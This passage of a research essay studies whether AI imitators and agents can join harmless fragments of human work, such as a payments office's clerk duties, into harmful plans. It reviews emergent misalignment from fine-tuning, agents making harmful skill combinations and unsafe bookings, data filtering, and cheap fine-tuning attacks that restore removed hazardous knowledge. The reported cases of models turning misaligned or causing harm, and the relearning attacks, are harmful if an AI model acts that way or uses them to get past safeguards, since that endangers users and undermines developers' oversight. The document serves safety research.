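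The request is much more likely to work for an imitator that follows written instructions. The robot results suggest that such an imitator would often succeed with a new combination of familiar steps, and office software doesn't require it to grip anything. A language model that can list the steps first would have a further advantage. But this is a guess based on experiments with robots and fictional facts, none of which used records of several people doing office work.

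The evidence is weakest on whether a language model with a full session log would join two clerks' behavior when nobody asked it to. Removing the O-type authors from Andreas's encyclopedia experiment would test this. Their beliefs made joined articles impossible to recognize. Without them, any article that combined beliefs held only by A-type authors with beliefs held only by B-type authors would have to be a join. Repeating the test with thousands of author types would show whether joins become more common as authors become harder to tell apart.

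## Whether harmless parts make harmful wholes

An imitator that joins fragments of different people's behavior is dangerous only if harmless fragments can combine into something harmful. It is easy to prove that they can, but much harder to say how often they do or what would single out a harmful combination from all the possible ones.

### Two safe parts and an unsafe pair

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proved that two agents can together reach a forbidden goal that neither could reach alone. Spera describes an agent by its capabilities and the rules by which some capabilities lead to others. The closure of a set of capabilities $A$, written $\operatorname{cl}(A)$, is everything an agent can reach by starting with $A$ and applying the rules until they add nothing new.

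The smallest case has three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, of which $f$ is forbidden. The only rule is that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together lead to $f$. One agent has $u_1$ and the other has $u_2$. Then

$$\operatorname{cl}(\{u_1\})=\{u_1\},\qquad \operatorname{cl}(\{u_2\})=\{u_2\},\qquad \operatorname{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\})=\{u_1,u_2,f\}.$$

Neither agent can reach anything new alone, but together they reach $f$. This couldn't happen if every rule needed only one capability, because at least one of the agents could then reach alone any given capability that the pair could reach.

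Suppose the payments office's software automatically pays every approved invoice from a registered supplier. Let $u_1$ be registering suppliers, $u_2$ approving invoices, and $f$ getting money to a supplier that nobody else has checked. Neither clerk can do $f$ alone, but an actor who does both jobs can. In the full office, which also has a payment clerk, an actor must do all three jobs to make an unchecked payment, so an inspector who tested every pair of jobs would find nothing wrong.

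The office's software lets every clerk do all three jobs, so each of them can already make an unchecked payment. The theorem therefore applies only if we define a clerk's capabilities as what she actually does. It then describes an actor who does whatever any of the clerks does. A memoryless imitator is roughly such an actor, but a perfect imitator is not. The theorem shows what can go wrong when an imitator pools people's habits, but not that imitators pool them.

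The result also leaves open how often harmless parts make a harmful whole, because one example is enough to prove it. Spera acknowledges that the phenomenon isn't new, and that security researchers have spent decades studying how people combine permissions to get access they shouldn't have. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs of AI agents using several tools included a step that needed more than one earlier result, but such steps are a normal part of useful work. In Spera's example of booking a trip to Paris, the agent can offer a discounted package only after it has arranged a flight, a hotel and insurance.

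*Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a related result about groups. No list of approved agents can be drawn up so that a pair is safe if and only if both members are on it. To see why, suppose the payments office has one careful registration clerk and one careless one, and one approval clerk who rechecks every supplier and one who trusts the register.

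| | Approval clerk rechecks | Approval clerk trusts the register |
|---|---|---|
| Careful registration clerk | Safe | Safe |
| Careless registration clerk | Safe | Unsafe |

A list of approved clerks that allows every safe pair must include the careless clerk, who is safe with one who rechecks, and the trusting clerk, who is safe with a careful one. But the list then also allows the careless clerk to work with the trusting one, which is the only unsafe pair. A stricter list could exclude that pair only by also excluding a safe one.

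The parts in these proofs can be harmless in only a weak sense. Franco and Gershenson also show that any dangerous program can be split into two programs, neither of which computes the same thing as the original. In their construction, the first program only scrambles the input, and the second unscrambles it and does nearly everything the original did. The second counts as harmless only because its behavior isn't identical to the original's. The clerks' fragments are harmless in a fuller sense, since an honest office needs each of them every day.

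### One plan in a billion

Suppose an imitator has learned 1,000 fragments, any of which can follow any other, and that a plan consists of four of them. There are then $1{,}000^4=10^{12}$ possible plans. If one in a billion is harmful, the number of harmful plans is

$$10^{12}\times10^{-9}=1{,}000.$$

With these made-up numbers, two people could reach opposite conclusions about the same imitator. One might focus on the thousand ways it could do harm that no demonstrator ever used, and the other on the fact that it will almost never use them. If it chose plans at random, it would have about a 0.1% chance of producing at least one harmful plan in a million sessions, and it would take about 690 million sessions before a harmful plan became more likely than not.

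Real imitators don't choose uniformly, so the share of plans that are harmful is a poor guide to how often harm occurs. In the payments office, the three jobs can fill three steps in 27 ways, and only one of these (3.7%) is to register, approve and pay. But the memoryless imitator does this in 8.3% of its sessions, because each screen leads naturally to the next step. Franco and Gershenson give a more extreme case, a program with an enormous number of states, only one of which is dangerous. The program passes through every state, so it is certain to reach the dangerous one if it runs long enough.

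### What singles out a harmful plan

Raising the chance of harm from one in a billion to about one in two means multiplying it by roughly half a billion, or $2^{29}$. This requires about 29 bits of information about which plans to choose. Franco and Gershenson make a similar argument about inputs that trigger a rare failure. A procedure that reliably finds such inputs must already contain about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits of information about where they are, where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of hitting one at random.

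At Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, a sentence of about 30 characters carries enough information to pick out a harmful plan. A request might narrow the choice at each step from 1,000 fragments to the ten most relevant, leaving $10^4=10{,}000$ plans. If these include all 1,000 harmful plans, one in ten is harmful. If the request was about something else, they may include none. So the ability to join fragments on request matters much more than a slight tendency to join them by accident.

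A program can also select plans by how well they serve a goal. Suppose it draws many random plans and keeps the one that scores best, and that harmful plans score highest. Drawing a million plans gives it a 0.1% chance of finding a harmful one, while drawing a billion gives it a 63% chance. The search is far easier if the program can tell after each step whether it is getting closer. It then compares 1,000 fragments at each of four steps, for a total of only 4,000 comparisons.

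Later training could have a similar effect. Suppose developers reward an imitator for its results but limit its KL divergence from the original imitator to 10 nats per session. If training raised the chance of a harmful plan from one in a billion to one in two and changed nothing else, the divergence would be

$$\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{10^{-9}}+\tfrac12\log\frac{0.5}{1-10^{-9}}\approx9.7\text{ nats},$$

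which is within the limit. But training can reward only what the imitator tries, and a one-in-a-billion plan probably won't come up in a million practice sessions. Rewards for partial progress would make it much easier to find.

The harm can happen without anyone wanting it. If the company rewarded the office imitator for paying invoices quickly, an unchecked payment would score well because the imitator didn't have to wait for another clerk.

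### Ninety harmless facts

In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported that harmless training examples had together made a model harmful. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 90 answers they had written to personal questions. The answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, but each one, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, was harmless and would also be true of many other people. The model adopted Hitler's persona and became broadly misaligned, meaning that it behaved harmfully well beyond the questions in the training data.

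A rough calculation shows how 90 weak clues can be enough. Suppose Hitler would be only twice as likely as the model's usual assistant character to give each answer. A single answer would then reveal little about which character gave it. But if the answers are independent, Hitler would be $2^{90}$, or about $10^{27}$, times as likely to give all 90. That would outweigh even a very strong initial bias toward the assistant.

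This doesn't explain why the model didn't just learn 90 separate answers. Betley and colleagues discuss this question for another of their experiments, in which they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 examples of bird names that people used in the 19th century but no longer use. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, and said that the United States had 38 states. A character who was old-fashioned only about birds would have explained the examples equally well, but the model's earlier training text contained many 19th-century speakers and presumably nobody like that, so a character from the 19th century was probably easier to learn. Betley and colleagues call this explanation speculative, but think that similar reasoning applies to their other experiments.

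If they are right, the model retrieved Hitler's persona rather than inventing it. Its earlier training text surely included a great deal about him, along with his own words. This fits the view, shared by Marks and colleagues and *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), that the assistant's own character also comes from pretraining. Similarly, Treutlein and colleagues' models had already learned about Paris before they inferred that it was the hidden city. So the experiment doesn't show an imitator behaving worse than all its demonstrators, because Hitler was effectively one of them.

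The researchers also deliberately took all 90 facts from one man's life. Facts from 90 different lives would probably not point to anyone in particular. A better test of whether a model can invent a harmful character would be to fine-tune it on harmless facts about several harmless people, and see whether it adopted a harmful character that appears nowhere in its earlier training text.

Retrieval alone may be enough to cause harm, though. A language model was probably trained on many accounts of employees who registered fake suppliers and approved their invoices. It could reproduce the whole plan from a news story, without having to combine the behavior of three honest clerks to arrive at the unchecked payment. Recombination therefore matters most for harmful plans that nobody has written down.

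### Tools that are safe one at a time

The best available counts of harmful combinations come from skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an AI agent a new ability, such as reading files or sending messages. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 1,520 skills from a public registry and defined ten forbidden combinations of abilities. For example, a skill that can both read files and send data over the internet might leak private documents. They found that 651 of the skills had none of these combinations, then examined all 211,575 possible pairs of those 651.

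An automatic scan flagged 22.25% of the pairs for having a forbidden combination between them. The researchers audited 200 of the matches, which two language models labeled first and a person then decided. They estimated that only 18.2% of all the matches were real risks (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%). This implies that roughly 4% of the pairs are risky, if pairs matching several forbidden combinations are no different from the rest.

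The 4% share of risky pairs is far higher than one in a billion, but it isn't a rate of harm, because a risky pair only makes a harmful act possible. The study also considered only pairs. There are about 45.8 million ways to choose three of the 651 skills, and some of those trios could be risky even if no pair within them is.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether having a risky pair of skills makes a model behave worse. They gave six models the same plainly risky request with different skills installed, and ran each combination three times. The models complied in 17 of 18 runs with no skills installed, 11 of 18 with a risky pair, and 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair. The request and the choice of model mattered more than the skills did. This fits the calculation above, in which the request determines how likely each behavior is among those the fragments make possible.

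Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, got a different result when the request was neutral. Each of their 150 cases paired a skill that could only look things up with one that could make changes. A run counted as harmful if the agent made an unsafe change to something the first skill had found. Across nine models, no runs were harmful when agents had only the first skill, and 1.4% were harmful when they had only the second. With both skills and an ordinary request, 33.6% of runs were harmful. The rate ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

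Xie and colleagues designed the cases so that joining the two skills would be harmful, and the 33.6% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. The results do show that agents can combine harmless abilities in harmful ways without being asked to do harm, and that some models almost never do.

They express the risk of a path, meaning a particular sequence of skills, as the chance that the agent follows it times the chance that it then causes harm. If there are $N$ paths with an average risk of $\bar r$, they approximate the total risk as

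$$R=1-(1-\bar r)^N.$$

They note that $N$ can grow as fast as $n^k$ for $n$ skills and paths of length $k$, and conclude that longer paths can create much more risk. That follows only if $\bar r$ doesn't shrink as $N$ grows. If an agent follows one complete path per session, the probabilities of all the paths can't add up to more than 1, so adding paths must make at least some of them less likely. The total risk depends on how much of the agent's probability goes to harmful paths. In the example with a trillion plans, choosing at random gives a total risk of one in a billion.

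### Harm without an attacker

Most research on this subject involves someone who wants the agent to do harm. Few studies look for harm that results from harmless steps when nobody intends it, and *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, calls this "an underexplored setting". None of the experiments described here trained an imitator on several people's harmless records and then counted the harmful plans it produced.

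The closest test is probably *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through its screen. It has 600 office tasks in which the instruction and every screen are harmless on their own. In one, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page shows that the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C. Another shows that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and that her doctors have told her to avoid water above 38 °C. No page mentions a conflict, and booking the session is harmful only because of the combination of these two facts.

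Each task also has a version where the user points out the danger in one sentence, and a harmless version where, for example, the water is at 32 °C. These are the results for some of the agents.

| Agent and reasoning setting | Does harm when the danger is only on the screens | Does harm when the user states the danger | Completes the harmless version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
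| Qwen3.8-Max, high | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, high | 17.5% | 1.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |

The most cautious agents can avoid nearly all of these harms, but they also leave more harmless work undone. The other agents often do harm that they would have avoided if the user had mentioned the danger.

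These agents had training beyond imitation, and Zhou and colleagues built a hidden danger into every task, so we can't use the rates to estimate how often an imitator would do harm in an ordinary office. Most recombination arguments also concern a different failure, in which a program combines things that people kept apart. These agents did harm because they failed to connect two facts before acting.

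But the unchecked payment involves both. The imitator joins the clerks' jobs because it fails to connect the invoice with the fact that it registered the supplier itself. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this second failure is common. Agents opened the page with the decisive fact in at least 99.3% of runs on the main tasks, so they rarely missed the fact because they hadn't opened the page. When the researchers showed some of the models the same pages and asked whether to go ahead, the models with reasoning turned on said to stop in 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks. But when they acted as agents, they went ahead in 18% to 51% of those tasks.

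The agent was much more likely to advise against a harmful action when it had seen the relevant fact recently. In another test, the researchers paused DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash just before it confirmed a booking and asked whether the action should go ahead. Its answer was to stop in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was on the booking site, but in only 2% to 14% when the fact was in an email the model had read several screens earlier.

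The test setup probably explains part of this. The agents kept a record of their own actions and replies but only the two most recent screenshots, so by then they usually couldn't see the email and had the fact only if they had written it down. Dropping old screenshots could make the office imitator lose track of who registered a supplier, just as summarizing its log could.

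## Whether removing the worst contributors limits what remains

An imitator can produce the unchecked payment by combining the work of three honest clerks. Leaving the worst people out of the training data, one of the most natural ways to make an imitator safer, therefore doesn't rule out such a payment.

### Deleting people from a mixture

Suppose a developer deletes a set $W$ of demonstrators and keeps the rest, $G$. Let $w(G)$ be the combined weight of the people in $G$. Dividing their weights by $w(G)$ makes them add up to 1 again, so the new mixture is

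$$P_G(\tau)=\sum_{i\in G}\frac{w_i}{w(G)}P_i(\tau).$$

According to the subtractive bound, the imitator trained on $G$ satisfies, for every behavior $E$,

$$\hat P_G(E)\le\max_{i\in G}P_i(E).$$

A perfect imitator of the new mixture satisfies this bound because the mixture bound holds for any group of demonstrators. Letting $E$ be the set of trajectories that do more than a given amount of harm gives a limit for each level of severity.

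Removing the worst contributor can make some harms more common, even when the imitator is perfect. Suppose each of the three honest clerks mistypes an amount in 2% of sessions, while the dishonest clerk never does. If all four clerks contribute equally to the data, the imitator mistypes in 1.5% of sessions. Without the dishonest clerk's data, it mistypes in 2%, which is still within the bound.

Deleting a contributor's records also leaves more histories that nobody in the remaining data could have produced. Suppose a user opens a session by attaching a forged delivery note, as only the dishonest clerk ever did. If his records are in the data, a perfect imitator continues as he would, which is bad but predictable. If his records have been deleted, the mixture of remaining contributors doesn't determine what the imitator does next.

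### What the honest records can be joined into

For a set of records $D$, the trajectories that a memoryless imitator can build by joining steps at shared states are

$$\mathcal J(D)=\{(s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots,s_n): s_0\text{ begins a run in }D,\ s_n\text{ ends one, and each }(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\text{ occurs in }D\}.$$

If the software always responds in the same way, a memoryless imitator that has learned $D$ exactly can produce every trajectory in $\mathcal J(D)$ and no others. These are the steps that matter in the payments office:

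| Screen and action | Clerks who took this step | Still there after deleting the dishonest clerk? |
|---|---|---|
| New supplier: registers it | Registration clerk | Yes |
| Invoice waiting: approves it | Approval clerk, dishonest clerk | Yes |
| Payment due: pays it | Payment clerk | Yes |
| Goods never arrived: approves the invoice anyway | Dishonest clerk | No |

Deleting the dishonest clerk's sessions prevents that clerk's own fraud, because nobody else approved an invoice when the screen showed that the goods were missing. But the first three steps remain, and each leads to the next, so the unchecked payment is still in $\mathcal J(D)$. The honest clerks would never make an unchecked payment, but the memoryless imitator trained on them does so in one session in twelve, so the subtractive bound is false for this imitator.

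The deletion even makes unchecked payments slightly more common, because the dishonest clerk's many ordinary sessions had taught the imitator to log out when a payment was due. Suppose he had as many sessions as each of the others, and hardly any of them involved missing goods. With his records, two of the three clerks who see an invoice waiting approve it, but only one of the three who see a payment due pays it. The imitator completes an unchecked payment after $\frac23\times\frac13=\frac29$ of its registrations, or about 22%. Without his records, the figure is $\frac12\times\frac12$, or 25%.

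Deleting records can't add a trajectory to $\mathcal J(D)$, since the remaining records contain no new steps. It can only change how often the imitator follows the trajectories that are left.

### A fragment that nobody else supplied

Deletion puts a harmful plan out of reach if the plan needs something that only the deleted data supplied. Let $F(\tau)$ be the fragments in a trajectory and $F(D_G)$ the fragments in the remaining records. As in Spera's proof about pairs of agents, let $\operatorname{cl}$ stand for everything that can be reached from a starting set, which here means the fragments a learner has or can infer. The condition is

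$$F(\tau)\not\subseteq\operatorname{cl}(F(D_G))\quad\text{for every }\tau\in E.$$

Removing the worst contributors rules out a plan only if every way of carrying it out includes at least one fragment that none of the remaining people supplied and that the learner can't infer from the rest. In that case, a learner that builds its behavior only from fragments it has or can infer can't complete the plan. If even one version of the plan has all its fragments available, and they fit together, a learner that recombines fragments may still produce it.

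Removing the worst contributors prevents a harmful outcome only if it removes every way the learner could reach that outcome, which is hard to do. For example, if a company deletes all approvals of payments for missing goods but keeps approvals of inflated prices, the learner can still learn to approve improper payments.

Filtering documents one at a time can also miss what a model could infer from them together. The models that recognized Paris from a list of distances inferred a fact that none of those documents stated, and a filter that judged the 90 harmless answers from Hitler's biography individually would have had no reason to remove any of them.

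*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) studies a version of this problem for single facts. Given rules for deducing facts from other facts, it defines what must be removed so that a target fact can no longer be deduced from the rest. For example, removing either the name of Ana's employer or the employer's location is enough to keep a model from deducing which city her employer is based in, so there can be more than one minimal set of deletions. The procedure works backward from the target, removing a premise from each possible deduction and then checking whether the model could deduce that premise from other facts. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) cites studies in which erased facts remained accessible through such logical connections or through paraphrases.

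The company could rule out the unchecked payment this way only by deleting every registration, every approval or every payment. All of these are honest work, and deleting any one kind would leave the imitator unable to do that job. The company could accept that limit and train three imitators, one on each clerk's records, with a separate login for each job. This would preserve the separation of duties for small programs trained from scratch, but a language model would already have learned something about all three jobs in pretraining.

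Even when a plan depends on a rare fragment, a filter has to find nearly every copy. Suppose 1,000 documents contain the fragment and a filter catches each one independently with probability 0.99. On average, ten will remain, and the chance that none remain is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. Whether ten are enough to learn from depends on the learner.

### People, documents and fragments

Most of what bad people do is ordinary. If the dishonest clerk had 10,000 sessions and 50 were fraudulent, deleting all his data would discard 9,950 useful sessions. Deleting only the fraudulent documents would discard just those 50 sessions, provided the company could recognize them. Deleting fragments of those sessions would remove only the false approvals and keep the rest.

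The argument for deleting everything a person contributed is that it also removes their frauds that nobody noticed. But web pages often don't identify their authors reliably, and the main filtering experiments delete documents or parts of documents instead.

Good people also supply, often unintentionally, parts that others can misuse. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French sentence. Nobody ranking the people who wrote those documents would have listed them as contributors of French.

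Rathi and Radford therefore filter individual tokens. Their classifier uses the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" could be a medical term or a computing one. They then either stop the model from learning to predict the medical tokens or replace those tokens with a placeholder. When they tried to remove medical knowledge and keep biology, token filtering harmed biology less than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge.

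They also point out a limit that applies however finely the data is filtered. The classifier finds tokens with medical content, but a developer wants to remove whatever data makes the model better at medicine, and some of it may contain no medical knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that whether data is harmful depends on its context. Finer filtering does nothing to prevent the unchecked payment, because no single token in the honest clerks' records is harmful.

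### Showing the learner what to avoid

Deleting the worst contributors' data removes information about what harm looks like. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) studies a learner that sees this information. It extends Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, in which a "language" is a set of strings.

An adversary secretly picks an allowed language $K$ from one list of candidates and a harmful language $H$ from another. The two may overlap. The adversary reveals strings one at a time, labeled by the language they come from, and eventually shows every string in each language. From some point on, the learner must produce only unseen strings that are safe (in $K$ but not in $H$). If there are only finitely many safe strings, it must eventually give a special answer meaning that it has nothing safe to produce.

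Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm always succeeds eventually when there is no harmful language to avoid. Anastasopoulos and colleagues proved that adding a harmful language makes the task much harder.

No algorithm can always work out exactly which strings are safe. Let the allowed language be all the integers, and suppose an adversary begins by labeling only 0, 2, 4 and so on as harmful. If the learner never concludes that all the other integers are safe, the adversary labels nothing else harmful and the learner stays wrong. If the learner does conclude this, the adversary reveals that −1 is harmful too, then −2 once the learner has adjusted, and so on. Either the learner gets stuck on a wrong answer at some step, or the corrections never stop, in which case all the negative integers are harmful and the learner never settles on the right answer.

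The second result is that producing safe strings, even without describing all of them, is at least as hard as identifying a language from examples, which E. Mark Gold showed in 1967 to be impossible in general. The obstacle in Gold's problem is that a larger language containing the true one fits all the same examples. A reliable safe generator would remove this obstacle. A learner could use it to look for strings that are in language A but not in language B, and if the generator can't produce any, A must lie inside B. The learner would eventually identify the true language by comparing the candidates in this way and always choosing one with no smaller candidate inside it. The proof works even if the generator may output anything when no safe string exists.

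Even a learner with exact descriptions of both languages may be unable to generate safe strings, because no procedure can always tell whether any exist. Such a procedure could also determine whether any given computer program ever stops, which is impossible. A hypothetical device that could tell whether safe strings exist wouldn't be enough on its own, but safe generation becomes possible if the learner has this device and can also identify both languages.

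The task is easier if every possible pair of allowed and harmful languages leaves infinitely many safe strings. The learner can then assume the smallest allowed language and the largest harmful one that fit the examples, and produce strings in the first that are outside the second. The task is also solvable if only finitely many allowed strings are harmful, because the adversary eventually shows all of those and the learner never has to repeat a string it has seen. Anastasopoulos and colleagues conclude that a very broad definition of harm can itself make safe generation intractable, but that safe generation is provably achievable under narrow definitions.

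How far this applies to behavior depends on what counts as a string. If strings are sentences, "I have checked this supplier" belongs to both languages because it can be true or a lie, and the learner would have to avoid it even when it is true. If each string is a complete session log, the true and false uses of that sentence appear in different strings. Logs with unchecked payments then don't overlap with the clerks' logs at all, so the office is one of the easy cases.

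A learner in this setting could avoid the unchecked payment after seeing only honest logs, as long as the set of honest logs was on its list of candidates. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm would eventually stop combining the clerks' work because it favors the smallest language that fits, a rule that an ordinary network lacks. The theory doesn't limit how many mistakes the learner makes or how long it takes before it succeeds.

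### Models trained without certain knowledge

Filtering experiments test the condition for deletion on real networks, though they delete topics rather than people. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, filtering the data to keep the models from learning specialist biology that could stand in for knowledge about biological weapons. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.36% in a shorter final stage.

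The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others. Their multiple-choice scores fell less, but that test was easy to game, since the longest answer was correct 46% of the time on the original version. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

How a particular virus mutated in a particular experiment fits the condition well. It is a precise fact that probably appears in only a few documents, and someone who has read everything else can't easily work it out.

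Rathi and Radford tested models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Rathi and Radford also calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. It would need about 1/7,000 of what the largest token-filtered model had used, and about 1/30 of what the largest document-filtered model had used. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew.

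These results depended on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text than necessary compensated for a weaker classifier but somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found something similar with a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Filtering out Spanish stories to keep the model from learning Spanish quickly became less effective when even a few got through. They propose setting aside part of the network for the unwanted topic. Examples flagged by a classifier can change only that part, which the developer erases after training. Unflagged examples of the same topic also tend to change mostly that part, so missed documents weaken this method less than they weaken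 filtering.

They also trained a larger model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. One filter dropped only the biology articles, and a stricter one also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. Restoring the model's ability to predict biology text took 85 million tokens of further training on such text after the first filter, and 92 million after the stricter one. The articles in neighboring fields had apparently taught the model only a little biology.

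### Abilities that survive deletion

Removing data has less effect when the remaining data can teach the same ability. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, much as a language model predicts words. They removed all viral proteins from the training data, and in one version they also removed close relatives of those proteins from other organisms.

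The evaluation measured how well the models ranked the effects of mutations. In the largest model, removing the viral proteins lowered the average correlation with laboratory measurements by 0.124 for viruses and left it almost unchanged for everything else. Among viruses, the correlation fell by 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza.

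The influenza figure may have barely moved because the model could learn what it needed from non-viral proteins, or because it had never learned much about influenza that filtering could remove. Maiwald and colleagues offer some support for the second explanation. They found that filtering tended to worsen the larger models' sequence predictions most for the families that the unfiltered model predicted best.

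Hacking is probably a clearer case of overlap, because breaking software and fixing it take many of the same skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Chinese company Moonshot removed data about cyberattacks and cyberdefense from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro but kept general coding. The model scored 81.0% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It therefore kept nearly nine-tenths of that version's score, and it still beat its predecessor. Moonshot also trained it with reinforcement learning, so some of its hacking ability may have come from practice rather than from anyone's text.

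Toxic or harmful conduct seems even harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that they weren't consistently harder to corrupt than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

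The condition for deletion suggests a reason. To be rude, a model needs only common words and some idea of what annoys people, and polite writers supply both. The unchecked payment is more like rudeness than like a fact about a virus, because people carry out each part of it every day.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that a practical filter has approved. These experiments don't settle whether dangerous plans can emerge this way, because they measure only what models know or how well models predict text. None of them removed the people who behaved worst from the training data and then checked whether the resulting model did anything worse than what the remaining people did.

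### Putting the missing fragment back

Somebody can later supply a missing fragment. The easiest way to supply many of them is to train the model further, which anyone can do once a developer has published its weights (the numbers that determine its behavior).

O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the removed kind of text, while earlier safeguards added after training usually failed within a few hundred steps. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such attack costs only about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle may be getting good training text, since the collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to create. Maiwald and colleagues restored the protein models' lost performance using the removed sequences, for at most about $80 of computing.

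In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make relearning harder by using the deleted documents as examples of what not to learn. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the most medical text. This resembles showing a learner the harmful language, but it comes with no guarantee.

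They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
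| DETER | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

At the larger size, relearning took about 20 times as much text with DETER as with document filtering alone. But every method eventually failed, and the amounts of text are small (100,000 tokens is about the length of a novel).

One filtered model recovered after a single novel's worth of text while another held up against 305 million tokens, but the two were measured very differently. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested for specific facts. Document filtering also left Glarou and Jaggi's models with a fair amount of medical knowledge. Before any retraining, filtering plus suppression raised the loss on medical questions above the unfiltered model's by about three times as much as filtering alone did.

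Retraining isn't always necessary. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary along with each question. The filtered models then did well. In terms of the condition, the available fragments include whatever is in the history $h$ as well as the training data, so a harmful plan is out of reach only if

$$F(\tau)\not\subseteq\operatorname{cl}\big(F(D_G)\cup F(h)\big)\quad\text{for every }\tau\in E.$$

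A model that can search the web may therefore find the missing fragment. A different safeguard, applied after training, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, and it did stop the models from using the summaries. No combination of safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text.

A filtered model can still use the removed knowledge if someone supplies it. This is a weakness of filtering, but it could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could connect the model to a database of the removed knowledge for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers, and give everyone else the model without the database.
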